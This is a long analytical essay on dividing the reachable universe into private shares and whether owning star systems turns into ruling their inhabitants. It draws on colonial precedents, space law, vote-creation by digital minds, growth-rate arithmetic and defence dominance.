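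An art installation has no inhabitants, so owning one gives control over how resources are used but no jurisdiction over people. But an owner who wants status, measured as x/z, can do just as well by lowering z as by raising x. Status is the only one of these wants that people can satisfy by making somebody else poorer, so it gives them a reason to seek power over other shares. People can easily limit this competition by agreement, though. Two rivals with a thousand galaxies each could both give up 999 and still be equal.

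(Some people might want to own galaxies simply as collector's items. They would be the cheapest to satisfy, since a certificate might do.)

### What happens to the rest

Premise 2 assumes that the owner decides what the rest of a share is for. But an owner who has no further use for it might sell it, give it away or ignore it without choosing a purpose for it.

An owner who sells a galaxy no longer controls what it is used for, but the buyer does, and probably bought it because they had plans for it. The seller also helps determine which plans those are, since selling to the highest bidder favours whoever most wants galaxies and can pay. The premise is therefore slightly wrong about who decides, but the argument still holds because the galaxy still serves a private owner's ends.

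Giving it away leaves the owner with more influence, since they pick the recipient and can attach conditions. A church, a foundation and a nephew will produce quite different galaxies. But an unconditional gift to everybody, to be used as they decide together, would defeat the argument, because it would shrink the private part of the future and so weaken premise 4.

A galaxy left alone uses up little of its mass. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life, so most of the mass would still be there for anyone who later learned to use it. But an owner who wants to keep the galaxy as a nature reserve must guard it against other people. Without guards, it goes to whoever sends the fastest probe, so an owner who doesn't care which of these happens has given up control to that person.

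So premise 2 is too strong. Owners can pass on the power to decide, and many might be glad to, but someone still has to make the decision. A law that lets them own the galaxy also lets them decide who gets it next.

### Capping a share, or paying it as income

Someone who wants to live as long as possible, or to be as many people as possible, can consume a galaxy. Limiting people to what they can consume would seem natural if nobody could consume that much, but since some people can, a legal cap would need to specify a number.

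A cap of one star each would be generous. Eight billion stars are at most 8% of the Milky Way and less than one part in a hundred billion of the stars in the reachable universe. A Sun-like star would supply its owner with a gigawatt for the 4 × 10²⁷ years worked out above, so even people who badly want a long life would do well. However, a star is still territory, and its owner could use it to run 2 × 10²⁵ minds at 20 watts each. The cap would limit the number of these minds but do nothing else for them.

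The alternative is to provide the share as an energy allowance near Earth, without title to the place the energy comes from. Anyone the holder created would live under the same public government as the holder, who would have no jurisdiction over them. The Sun alone could supply a gigawatt to everyone fifty million times over, so the allowance requires no galaxies.

Most of the galaxies' value could not be brought home to pay out, because fuel is even harder to send back than messages. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much mass a civilisation could bring back to a single supercluster if it spread at light speed and converted mass into thrust perfectly. Nothing from beyond about 8.2 billion light years would arrive, and only 7.7% of the reachable mass would. If the civilisation could not use diffuse gas and dark matter to power the journey, the yield would fall about a hundredfold. More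 than nine-tenths of the reachable mass must be used where it is or left alone, so any scheme of income shares must address who decides what happens to it.

How much the holder gives up depends on the shape of their wants. For someone whose wants level off at around a gigawatt, the income is as good as the Galaxy. Someone with logarithmic wants gives up a good deal, but might accept if the alternative were risky. Someone with linear wants gives up nearly everything. They should prefer a one in 20 billion chance of getting the whole Galaxy to a guaranteed single Sun, because the Galaxy is worth 23 billion Suns to them.

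This makes consumption shares less useful for buying off people who might seize control. A modest share satisfies people who would be content with a very nice life, but they were probably never the main danger. It does least to satisfy the people most tempted to gamble for everything. Few people have purely linear wants, and someone who enjoys being alive may not want to risk their life on a coup at any odds. But people with strong linear wants would accept a small share only if they had little chance of getting more, or if they expected the rest to go to something they liked.

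The second condition is easier to meet for altruists than for egoists. An altruist who wants as many happy lives as possible doesn't need to own the galaxies that support them, and loses little by accepting an income and a vote if the public is likely to want much the same thing. An egoist who wants 10³⁵ copies of themselves will not get them from any electorate.

The electorate, or whoever acts for it, would have a great deal to decide. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democratic institutions could keep supplying public goods, redistributing wealth peacefully and correcting their own mistakes even in the far future. It is wary of the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully before making irreversible choices, because it could become illiberal in practice despite sounding liberal. If that is right, the public would have to use some of the remainder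 before everybody has finished thinking, through markets, votes or both, and live with disagreement about the results.

A cap would therefore raise the stakes of politics. If each person owned one star and everything else were held in common, almost the whole future would depend on political influence, and anyone with strong linear wants would have good reason to seek it. They could no longer buy galaxies, but they might spend a great deal to buy influence over the people who allocate them.

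## Whether owning a star system means ruling it

Most property owners on Earth don't govern anyone. A landlord can set the rent and forbid pets but can't try a tenant for theft, and if the landlord turns off the heating, the tenant can ask the authorities to make them turn it back on. Premise 3 is that private settlements will have inhabitants and that distance will leave the owner's agents as the only effective authority over them, so the inhabitants will have no outside authority to appeal to.

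Owning a star system does not by definition mean ruling it, but an owner who settles a distant one could end up ruling it with almost no effort.

### How a title turns into a government

The owner of a star system decides who settles it. Companies on Earth choose their workers too, but those workers already have their own opinions. If the settlers are digital minds created on arrival, the owner (or whoever designs them for the owner) also decides what they want, whom they trust and what they consider fair. Even an owner who would rather not influence them has to choose their initial dispositions, because a mind has to start with some.

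The owner also has what the settlers need to stay alive. In June 2026, Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon* proposed that if SpaceX builds the first permanent settlements on Mars, it should own an area about the size of Singapore, or 0.0005% of the planet. This is a small share of the land, but at first it would contain all the breathable air on Mars. Colonists who stayed at least five years could buy shares in the land at a discount, which would give them some say as investors, but those who lost a shareholder vote would still depend on the company for air.

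Even a country can be in this position. In October 2026, Ukraine's military abruptly lost some of its access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, which it uses for battlefield communications and, through a military version, to intercept Russian drones. Elon Musk attributed the decision to the U.S. government (Jewett, 2026, *Musk Says U.S. Government is in Control of Starlink Speeds*). Two weeks later, he accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service through a loophole that had since been closed (Yildirim, 2026, *Musk Claims Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service*). Whichever account is right, Ukrainians had no vote on the decision, though they had an army, allies and the world's attention, and they got the service back before the end of the month.

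A mind running on the owner's computer would have much less to bargain with. The owner could pause it, edit it or run it at a tenth of its normal speed without building a prison, and evicting it would mean switching it off.

An owner in space would also need some way to keep other people out. Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, argues that some things are "natural property" because their owners can defend them without a state. A mining settlement on an asteroid might qualify, since its residents could use the rock for shelter and throw it at ships that try to land. This is a good explanation of how a title could survive without courts, but the same defenses would also keep out officials enforcing a court order, so the owner could probably ignore a court's rulings.

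Friedman thinks ordinary courts could work if space stayed part of Earth's economy, because most people doing business in space would own property on Earth. A court could then seize the house of someone who mistreated their colonists. The court loses this leverage once a settlement makes everything it needs and its owner no longer has property on Earth.

Some people see this as the attraction. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote that outer space offers a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics." That may be true for the owner, but the people living on the estate would still be subject to politics, and the owner would hold all the political power.

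An owner could give this power away. They could give each mind ownership of its own computer and power supply, set up an elected council and tell the defence systems to obey it. An owner who later regretted this would be too far away to reverse it. So owning a star system doesn't have to mean ruling it for ever. But the inhabitants would owe their freedom to the owner's generosity, and other star systems might have less generous owners.

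### Minds that agree by design

Owners might answer that they aren't ruling anybody against their will. If a billion minds like the creed, the computers and the owner, it isn't obvious that anyone has grounds to complain.

In 1748, the philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country where they were born. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The man doesn't accept the captain's authority just by staying on board. A mind created in someone else's distant star system is in much the same position, except that the system's owner may also have designed the mind.

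The designed mind sincerely approves of its situation when it wakes up, unlike Hume's passenger, who might be furious. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating artificial people who want to serve, partly because a life spent doing what one wants can be good, even if someone else arranged the wants. Humans don't choose the values they start with either. We don't usually conclude that a contented monk's vow of obedience is void just because his parents were devout.

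What the monk's consent has, and the designed mind's may lack, is some connection with whether the arrangement is any good. Let G mean that an arrangement is good for the person living under it, and B that it is bad. Hearing the person agree should multiply an observer's odds in favour of G by

P(agrees | G) / P(agrees | B).

For an adult who is free to refuse, this ratio is well above 1. If the designer has made certain that a mind will agree either way, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the mind's agreement is no evidence. Devout parents have far less control than this over whether their children agree.

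Consent also gives permission. People can agree to things that are bad for them, such as a boxing match, and their agreement makes it acceptable for someone else to hit them. Perhaps a designed mind can give permission in the same way, since its wish to agree really is its own. But permission matters largely because it leaves a decision to the person who will bear the consequences. If the person who benefits fixed the answer in advance, that person made the decision. This objection is stronger the more tightly the designer fixed the answer, and it applies fully only when the mind could never have refused, so it doesn't rule out permission from every designed mind.

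The minds might still have wonderful lives under an owner, which could well be better than miserable lives under a parliament. The case for the arrangement would then rest on how well their lives go, and their agreement would add little to it. Somebody other than the owner ought to check how well they are living.

An owner could make the inhabitants' agreement mean more by giving them self-respect and the freedom to explore and reject the values they start with. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that anyone who creates artificial minds with human-like moral standing should do this. The owner could also show the inhabitants other ways of life and see how many change their minds. If none of a billion ever does, it is more likely that they were designed to agree than that they are governed extremely well. Similarly, a right to leave is useless to a mind that can't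 want to leave.

This freedom threatens some owners' plans. Someone who wants a galaxy devoted to one creed for ever has a strong reason to create minds that will never doubt it. Owners who want to fill a galaxy with happy people have less reason to do this, but they may still prefer inhabitants who won't reorganise everything after a thousand years.

### Landowners who governed

*Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* uses the record of earlier colonies to examine what kind of authoritarian government space settlements might have. Some of those cases were terrible, but in a few the owners lost the power to govern and kept their property. Unlike those owners, the owner of a star system might be able to design its inhabitants.

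Pennsylvania is the closest precedent for a share handed out as a reward. In March 1681, Charles II gave William Penn about 45,000 square miles of North America to settle a £16,000 debt the Crown had owed Penn's late father, an admiral. Penn had to give the king two beaver skins a year and a fifth of any gold or silver found there. The charter also made him the colony's ruler. He could make laws with the freemen's assent, appoint judges and pardon most crimes.

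But the Crown kept some control. Penn had to send the colony's laws to London within five years, where the Crown could annul them, and colonists could appeal to the king. In 1692, the Crown transferred the government from him to the governor of New York. Penn got it back two years later, and he owned the land throughout.

William Penn's heirs showed why it is risky to let one family both own the land and govern it. They told their deputies in Pennsylvania to refuse any tax on the family's estates, even in the 1750s, when the colony needed money to defend its frontier. The assembly sent Benjamin Franklin to London to complain, and in 1760 the king's Privy Council allowed a tax on the estates, with conditions. An outside authority was able to overrule the family, but appealing to it took years and a voyage across the Atlantic.

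New Jersey separated ownership from rule more fully. The Duke of York had granted the territory to two friends in 1664, and their rights passed to a growing number of proprietors who claimed both the land and the power to govern it. Many settlers disputed both claims, and by 1700 rioters were breaking up courts. In April 1702, the proprietors surrendered the government to Queen Anne but kept their title to the land. They went on selling it for centuries, and the proprietors of East Jersey dissolved their board only in 1998.

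This is probably the best precedent for a consumption share, since the owners stayed rich and somebody else governed. But the proprietors still had a good deal of political influence after they gave up jurisdiction. Lewis Morris, who became royal governor in 1738, was one of them, and his son was chief justice in the 1740s, when settlers with rival land titles were breaking one another out of jail.

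King Leopold II of Belgium controlled both the land and the government of the Congo Free State. In 1885, the European powers and the United States recognised him as the personal sovereign of the territory, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium. The Belgian parliament had no authority there. Leopold, who never visited, declared all "vacant" land to be the property of his state, claimed its rubber and ivory, and used a private army to make people collect them. Soldiers took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the deaths vary widely, but many run into the millions.

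Leopold had promised to protect the inhabitants. The treaty that underpinned the new state required it and provided for an international commission on the Congo River, but the powers never set the commission up. Missionaries and journalists exposed the abuses, a British consul, Roger Casement, confirmed them in a report published in 1904, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908. The inhabitants lacked protection because no court or official within their reach answered to anyone except Leopold. Distance was not the main obstacle, since a steamship could reach the Congo in a few weeks.

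The last and much smaller case is Chickasaw, a town outside Mobile, Alabama. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the town, including its houses, streets and sewers, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. He arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious literature near the post office without the company's permission, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespassing. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to three. The company still owned the streets, but Justice Hugo Black wrote that ownership "does not always mean absolute dominion" and that people in a company town had the same freedom of speech and religion as people in any other town.

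The Court later refused to extend this rule to shopping centres, so it had to decide which private places were enough like towns for it to apply. A planet with a billion inhabitants would presumably be enough like one.

Separation worked in New Jersey and Chickasaw because an authority independent of the owner had judges and officers nearby who could overrule the owner on the owner's land. In Pennsylvania such an authority acted more slowly, and the Congo had none. The wording of the deeds seems to have mattered much less, since New Jersey's proprietors had once claimed powers much like Penn's, and Leopold's treaty made generous promises.

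The inhabitants' own position surely explains part of the contrast. English colonists had weapons, assemblies and friends in London, and Marsh had constitutional rights, whereas the European powers gave the Congolese almost no standing. An outside authority protects people only if it recognises them as people with claims against the owner. Digital minds might not be recognised in this way, and minds designed to be content wouldn't riot, petition or send representatives to an outside authority.

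### What space law tries to separate

The Outer Space Treaty is also an attempt to separate ownership from jurisdiction. Article II bars countries from claiming territory in space, but under Article VIII, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, much as it would over a ship at sea.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 adds private property to this arrangement. It allows American citizens to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, and states that the United States is not thereby asserting sovereignty over those bodies. A miner can own platinum taken from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* explains that the usual justification is an analogy with fishing. Nobody can own the high seas,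 but someone who catches a fish there can own it.

This separation works fairly well for cargo, because its owner can take it away and nobody lives in it, but it begins to fail when two miners want the same deposit. The Space Review guide notes that if a government protected its own company's operation from a foreign one, other countries could say it was exercising sovereignty over the ground. A company that mines a small enough asteroid may also occupy all of it.

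Whether anyone can own land in space is a harder question, and people were still arguing about it in 2026. Reason favours the reading that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty binds only nations, because a law that names one kind of claimant doesn't restrict the others. It also cites Alan Wasser and Douglas Jobes, who distinguish between conferring a title, which a government may not do, and recognising one that settlers have established for themselves. Some object that governments must supervise private companies. Wasser and Jobes reply that a supervisor can be barred from doing what the people supervised may do, just as a baseball coach isn't allowed to run onto the field and catch the ball.

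According to the Space Review guide, most lawyers reject the loophole. Private activities in space count as national activities under the treaty, and the people who carry them out remain under their government's jurisdiction. A company's claim to land would therefore count as its government's claim, which Article II forbids. This looks like the better reading of the treaty, though countries could amend it or leave it with a year's notice.

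On either reading, somebody rules inhabited land that is privately owned. If the majority is right, a private title depends on a government's claim to the territory. If Reason is right, it doesn't, and the owner is left as the obvious local authority. The government that registered the owner's spacecraft could still intervene, but its jurisdiction might not extend far, since a digital mind created on another planet, in a computer made from local rock, was never launched and is not obviously anyone's "personnel".

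Landry (2013), in *A Tragedy of the Anticommons*, accepts that ownership and sovereignty would eventually be combined. Under his plan, whoever takes possession first would get property rights without sovereignty, subject to regulation, and could obtain territorial sovereignty later by meeting conditions modelled on those for statehood. This is a sensible way to encourage investment, but if the founder still owns everything when the settlement qualifies, the founder could end up both owning and governing it, much as William Penn did in Pennsylvania under his 1681 charter.

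No one has to choose yet, because NASA's planned Moon base will have neither a private owner nor permanent residents. As Salter points out, it will be government property, with government employees on rotation. No one has the means to enforce a choice, either. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that the treaty created no court or police force. Seventy countries have signed the Artemis Accords, American-led principles for activity on the Moon and beyond, but these are not binding. The Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that whoever settles there first could set the rules for everyone else.

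At least one company, SpaceX, has already put the rules it would like for Mars into its contracts. Starlink's customers agree that Mars is a "free planet" where no government on Earth has authority, and that they will resolve any disputes there through "self-governing principles", to be established in good faith when people settle the planet. SpaceX has kept this clause for years. It was still in the terms for Starlink's aviation customers in March 2026 and is in the 2026 terms for Starlink in Australia. For American customers, Texas law governs disputes on Earth or the Moon.

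Salmeri (2020), a specialist in space law, argued that the clause is void because international law applies on Mars under the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States can't escape its obligations through a contract between a company and its customers. He is surely right, and a customer's agreement with an internet provider can't remove anyone's jurisdiction over another planet. But a void clause can still describe what happens if no court can act. The American terms for Starlink also let the company end a customer's service for "its convenience after proper notice", which is ordinary for an internet provider but would be alarming if the company supplied the customer's air.

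### How far away a government can be

People on Mars could at least hold a discussion with people on Earth, since a radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel between the planets, according to The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*. Kevin Kohler observes, according to Forethought, that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires* gives a similar limit of about 110 days' journey from the capital.

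| Destination | One-way delay for a message from Earth | Compared with three months |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, at its farthest | 24 minutes | Less than one five-thousandth |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 17 times as long |
| The far side of the Milky Way | About 75,000 years | 300,000 times as long |
| Andromeda | About 2.5 million years | 10 million times as long |

Light travels a quarter of a light year in three months. All the solar system's planets are well within that distance, but the Sun is the only star that is. If Kohler's limit were a hundred times too low, a government on Earth could reach 25 light years, which would add only a couple of hundred of the Galaxy's stars.

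The limit is probably too low. Letters from Manila to Spain went through Mexico and often took a year or more, yet Spain held the Philippines from 1565 to 1898. For most of that time it kept a royal court in Manila, and it held a formal inquiry into each governor's conduct at the end of his term. When orders no longer made sense by the time they arrived, Spanish officials overseas had a customary reply, "I obey but do not comply." Spain could govern despite a delay of a year, but it had to keep judges on the spot and tolerate some disobedience. But a message to the nearest star would take about four times as long as a letter to Manila did.

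Forethought adds that nobody knows how quickly a government's hold weakens as the delay grows. The rate may also depend on how fast the governed think. A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human would experience the 24-minute delay to Mars as more than five months, so an Earth government might be unable to control a settlement of such minds even on Mars. Minds that ran very slowly could wait more patiently for an answer, but this wouldn't help a victim much, because an owner's agents could still delete someone in a second.

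People can follow rules even where the authority that made the rules can't reach. In ancient times, couriers carried word of the new moon from Jerusalem so that distant communities could keep holy days on the right dates. Many communities that the couriers couldn't reach in time celebrated festivals for two days to be safe. Jews outside Israel still often do, though a calculated calendar removed the uncertainty long ago. Settlers who believe in a law may likewise follow it for thousands of years even if no one enforces it. But in a private star system, the owner decides which laws the settlers believe in.

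The same delay limits the owner. Penn crossed the Atlantic twice to deal with his colonists, and in 1701 he agreed to a new constitution that gave their assembly more power. An owner on Earth who sent a correction to Andromeda would wait five million years to learn whether anyone had obeyed it. Such an owner is more like the author of a constitution than a king, because the owner sets the rules at the start and the agents rule from then on, whether or not they keep doing what the owner wanted.

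Premise 3 therefore holds for distant star systems where the owner keeps control of the agents' instructions and nobody sends another authority with the agents, but not for the solar system, where governments can, if they choose, set up courts able to enforce rulings against an owner.

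## How a share can grow into power over other people's shares

An owner can rule everyone in a thousand star systems without having any power over the people in the next one. Premise 5 is that shares grow, or give their holders power over people outside them. If this holds, someone who starts with a hundredth of everything might end up running most of it by buying other people's claims, growing faster than other owners, creating voters or using force. People have proposed rules against all of these.

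### Buying other people's claims

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2040* in July 2026, has one of the most detailed schemes for distributing the universe's resources. The group put it in the epilogue and a supplement on space governance rather than the main text. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team worried about putting off policymakers in Washington by describing which kind of auction would decide who gets how many galaxies.

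Each person gets a ticket worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. The epilogue describes a plan to give a tenth of all resources to people who behaved altruistically. Holders can sell their claims for assets on Earth, though the team has suggested a waiting period, which it considers somewhat paternalistic. The team concedes that because people can sell, those who were already wealthy end up in control. It presents this as acceptable given a future in which even the poorest are rich by the standards of 2026.

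Suppose nine-tenths of the tickets come up for sale and people buy them in proportion to their current wealth. Someone with $500 billion, a little under 0.1% of the world's wealth, would go from two galaxies to nearly 17 million. One round of trading would turn an equal division into something close to the present distribution of wealth. Concentration might not go much further, because most people who cared little about galaxies would already have sold, and the remaining owners would have less reason to sell to one another.

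The commenter UmamiCuboid doubts that trading would get even that far. Giving everybody such a valuable asset would flood the market, and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Some people will also want to keep their galaxies, perhaps so that new life there can worship them.

The shortage of money probably won't stop the trade. If many people sell their tickets, the price will fall, and someone with no use for a galaxy may accept very little for it. Buyers could also pay in energy. With a millionth of the Sun's output, a buyer could offer ten billion people 40 gigawatts each, and one gigawatt is enough for a life of extreme luxury. But if most people want to keep their galaxies, as some surely will, buyers can do little to get them.

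The July 2026 reply to the epilogue compares the tickets to Russia's privatisation vouchers, which many people sold for cash. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because some of the best-known fortunes came from a different scheme. In 1995, the government borrowed from a few banks and put up its remaining stakes in oil and metal companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks or their allies got the stakes cheaply in auctions they had helped to run. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this.

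The reply's proposal to make shares inalienable has precedents. American law stops people from selling their Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and many countries ban the sale of organs. Perhaps a closer precedent is the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, which gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations that would own about 44 million acres. Holders could not sell their shares for twenty years. Before the restriction expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. The large regional corporations have kept it. The owners of galaxies could hold a similar vote on whether to keep their shares inalienable.

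People can lose control of an asset without selling it, though. When Czechoslovakia distributed vouchers in 1992, citizens entrusted about 70% of theirs to investment funds, and some fund managers later stripped the companies they controlled. Similarly, someone who owned two galaxies but no spacecraft would need a contractor. If the contractor designed the probes and the minds aboard them, it might end up running the galaxies even though it didn't own them. To prevent this, a ban on sales would have to cover management too, which would make it much harder to write.

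It would also stop many trades that benefit both sides. Suppose Ann wants a comfortable life near Earth and Bob wants as many galaxies as he can get. Both would be happy to swap Ann's two galaxies for a gigawatt of Bob's power. The reply is that the law already forbids people from selling their own future in some ways, such as by selling themselves into slavery, and that nearly everyone would find some use for a galaxy, even if they only mined it and sent the output home.

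A civilisation could mine nearby galaxies and bring the material home, but it could recover less than a tenth of the mass within its reach this way. If Ann's galaxies are too far away to mine, she can personally enjoy them only by selling them. A ban on sales would take away the consumption she wanted and leave her with control over how the galaxies are used, which she didn't want. The rule that best prevents concentration of ownership therefore also makes it hardest to treat galaxies as mere wealth.

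A limit on holdings would do less damage. If nobody could own more than 1,000 of the ten billion tickets, there would always be at least ten million owners, and Ann could still sell to Bob until he reached the limit. Bob might then get friends, companies or copies of himself to hold more tickets on his behalf, so somebody would have to check who really controlled each ticket.

The other proposal, releasing the universe in stages, would slow the concentration of shares. If each stage releases a tenth, someone who buys 1% of the first stage owns only 0.1% of the universe, and needs to do equally well in the other nine to reach 1%. People can also fix mistakes between stages, which they can't do if everything is handed out at once.

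But the winners of the first round will have more to spend in the second, and may have used their winnings to make themselves smarter. The reply accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for this. Russia's experience is discouraging, because the stakes that went so cheaply in 1995 were ones the state had held back from the first round. A reserve protects small owners only if the early winners don't run the later sales.

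### Growing faster than everyone else

An owner who never buys anyone out can still overtake them. Let x be what one holder has and y what everybody else has, and suppose they grow at steady rates g₁ and g₂. Then x(t) = x₀e^(g₁t) and y(t) = y₀e^(g₂t). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio between them:

r(t) = r₀e^(dt), where d = g₁ − g₂.

If r is the ratio of the holder's resources to everyone else's, the holder's share of the total is r/(1 + r), which reaches half when r = 1. A holder with 1% of the total starts at r₀ = 1/99 and reaches half after ln(99)/d years, where d is the difference between the two growth rates. If the holder's resources grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, d is 0.01 and reaching half takes about 460 years.

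A lead that size doesn't require special talent. If everyone earns 5% a year on their holdings, someone who reinvests all their earnings increases their holdings by 5% a year, while people who spend a fifth of their earnings increase theirs by 4%.

| Starting share | Years to reach half, growing 0.1 points faster | 1 point faster | 10 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,600 | 460 | 46 |
| 0.093% (a $500 billion fortune today) | 7,000 | 700 | 70 |
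| A ten-billionth (one ticket) | 23,000 | 2,300 | 230 |

The starting share has little effect on how long its holder needs to catch up with everyone else combined, because that time depends on the logarithm of the share. The holder of one ticket starts with a hundred-millionth of what the 1% holder has but needs only five times as long.

Differences in growth rates could be much larger in an automated economy. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United States growing at 150% a year and China at 100%. If the two economies began equal, the American one would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. A holder who started with 1% of the total and had the same growth advantage over everyone else would hold half of it in about 21 years.

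These calculations all assume that there is room to grow. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is some 20 trillion times that, so energy use can double only 44 times before it reaches the Sun's full output. If it doubled every year, that would take 44 years. By then, a lead of one percentage point would have multiplied the ratio r by only about 1.55, and the 1% holder would have about 1.5%. At 5% growth a year, reaching the limit would take more than 600 years, long enough for the same lead to give the 1% holder most of the Sun's output. Slower growth therefore favours patient savers, unless their lead shrinks as growth slows.

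Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how fast anyone can expand. After t years, probes sent in every direction can have settled a sphere no more than t light years in radius. Its volume is proportional to t³, so it grows at a rate of at most 3/t a year, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Once the whole frontier is growing by less than 1% a year, nobody can keep growing a percentage point faster than their neighbours.

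Once every star has an owner, growth in this sense stops, because one holder's claims can increase only if another's decrease, and saving alone takes nothing from anyone. A thrifty owner may still end up with most of the remaining fuel after spendthrift neighbours have burned theirs. That owner would then have power over anyone who wanted to buy some, but the neighbours would already have had the use of their own shares.

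This is a reason to assign claims before the probes leave. If people can keep whatever they grab, they have an incentive to race. Forethought warns that they might waste a good part of the resources they reach on pushing more probes closer to light speed. The race would also favour whoever cares most about acquiring resources.

In *AI 2040*, governments deal with unequal growth on Earth by agreeing to confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. They also limit each nation to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. This stops a country from racing ahead of others that are also at the limit, but a country that grows at 50% a year would still fall behind a rival that doubles. The limit also doesn't equalise growth among the people inside a country, and a few of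 them could end up owning most of what the country gains.

A tax could do that more directly. If someone's holdings grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, a yearly tax of 1% on those holdings would cancel the advantage. The tax only has to last until everything has an owner, but it has to be collected on capital in space during the same decades when some owners will be moving capital there to avoid tax.

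### Creating voters

The harmless-share idea leaves government with everyone, so an owner might try to gain power by creating a large share of the voters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that digital minds can copy themselves about as fast as they can get hardware. If every copy has a vote and anyone may make copies, whoever makes the most copies will win elections. Preventing this requires limiting either the right to make copies or the right to an equal vote.

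An owner could do this with far less than a star. At 20 watts per mind, a one-gigawatt power station could run 50 million voters, roughly the population of South Korea. Outnumbering humanity would take 160 gigawatts, less than a twentieth of the electricity the world generates today. Digital minds may at first need far more power than brains do, but an owner with a whole star could run them even if they were very inefficient.

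Landowners have created voters before. After Catholics in Ireland gained the right to vote in 1793, many Irish landlords gave tenants leases for life on small plots. A tenant with such a lease worth forty shillings a year could vote, and because voting was public, the landlord could check that he had voted as instructed. This worked for about thirty years, until tenants defied their landlords in Waterford in 1826 and in Clare in 1828, where they elected Daniel O'Connell, the leader of the campaign for Catholic rights. In 1829 Parliament let Catholics sit as members but raised the property requirement for voting to ten pounds, which cut the Irish county electorate from about 216,000 to 37,000.

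The landlords lost control because their tenants had interests and opinions of their own. An owner who designs the voters can avoid this problem.

Counting all the clones of one person as a single claimant is obviously right for exact copies made the day before an election, but it becomes less fair as time passes. Two copies who have lived apart for a century may disagree about everything, and the rule would still give these two people one vote between them. Owners could also get around the rule by changing each copy's mind slightly, or by creating new minds that resemble nobody but reliably agree with the owner. The July 2026 reply, which suggested the rule, answers that forcing offspring to share one's views might violate the universal rights in the epilogue. That would help only if someone could tell forced agreement from an ordinary upbringing.

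Another rule would divide a person's vote among the minds they create. A person with one vote who created 999 minds would share it equally with them, so each would have a thousandth. Nobody could then gain influence by creating voters, and officials would not have to decide who counts as a copy. But a billion people descended from one founder would permanently have the same combined voting power as one person with no descendants. This would disadvantage the descendants, because votes help people protect their interests, and a billion people have far more interests to protect than one person does.

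It may be better to limit what votes can do. If no majority can move a galaxy from one owner to another, a billion obedient voters would do little to help an owner take other people's shares. But the same rule would prevent a democratic majority from taxing the largest owners or correcting an unfair division. An owner who commands most of the votes might also be able to repeal the rule unless it can never be amended, and a permanent rule would lock in the original division along with its mistakes.

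### Taking by force

None of these rules will stop an owner who is able to take what they want by force. Whether any owner is able to do so depends a good deal on defence dominance, the degree to which defending resources is easier than seizing them.

Distance is the best reason to expect defenders to have the advantage. An attacker who wants to occupy a star system must carry equipment across light years and then slow down, probably in full view. The defender has the star's whole energy output and may have had thousands of years to prepare. A losing defender might also destroy whatever the attacker came for.

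But an attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't have to slow down. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light has as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. It would arrive soon after the light from its launch, so defenders ten light years away would have about five weeks' warning. A planet can't dodge, though a scattered swarm of small habitats might. Star systems may be hard to conquer but easy to ruin, in which case owners could stop their neighbours from taking their stars but might still have to give in to threats.

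The worst threats would not depend on the size of a share. Forethought cites a list by Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, of ways one civilisation might destroy others. Perhaps the most extreme is vacuum decay, which would create a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle in its path. Nobody knows whether it is physically possible to trigger vacuum decay, but if it is, the owner of a single star could use the threat of it to extort everyone within range.

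Very large owners can threaten their neighbours even where defence is strong. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 times the defender's resources to win. An owner who can use the resources of 1,001 systems can then take a neighbour's single system. The attacker would use up a thousand systems' worth of resources to gain one, so owners who only want more resources should leave their neighbours alone. But that loss would not deter an owner who hates how the neighbours live or fears what they might do later. The light-speed limit reduces this danger, because an owner whose galaxies are a billion light years apart can't easily gather their forces in one place.

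Defence dominance also protects holdings that were acquired unfairly. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if settlers can hold star systems against any attack, the first division of them could last indefinitely. That is reassuring if the division is fair, but if one country or company takes most of the stars before anyone can object, the same advantage makes its gains permanent. MacAskill's worry begins with resources in the solar system that nobody owns yet. Forethought explains that a single country or company could seize them to extend a temporary lead in technology.

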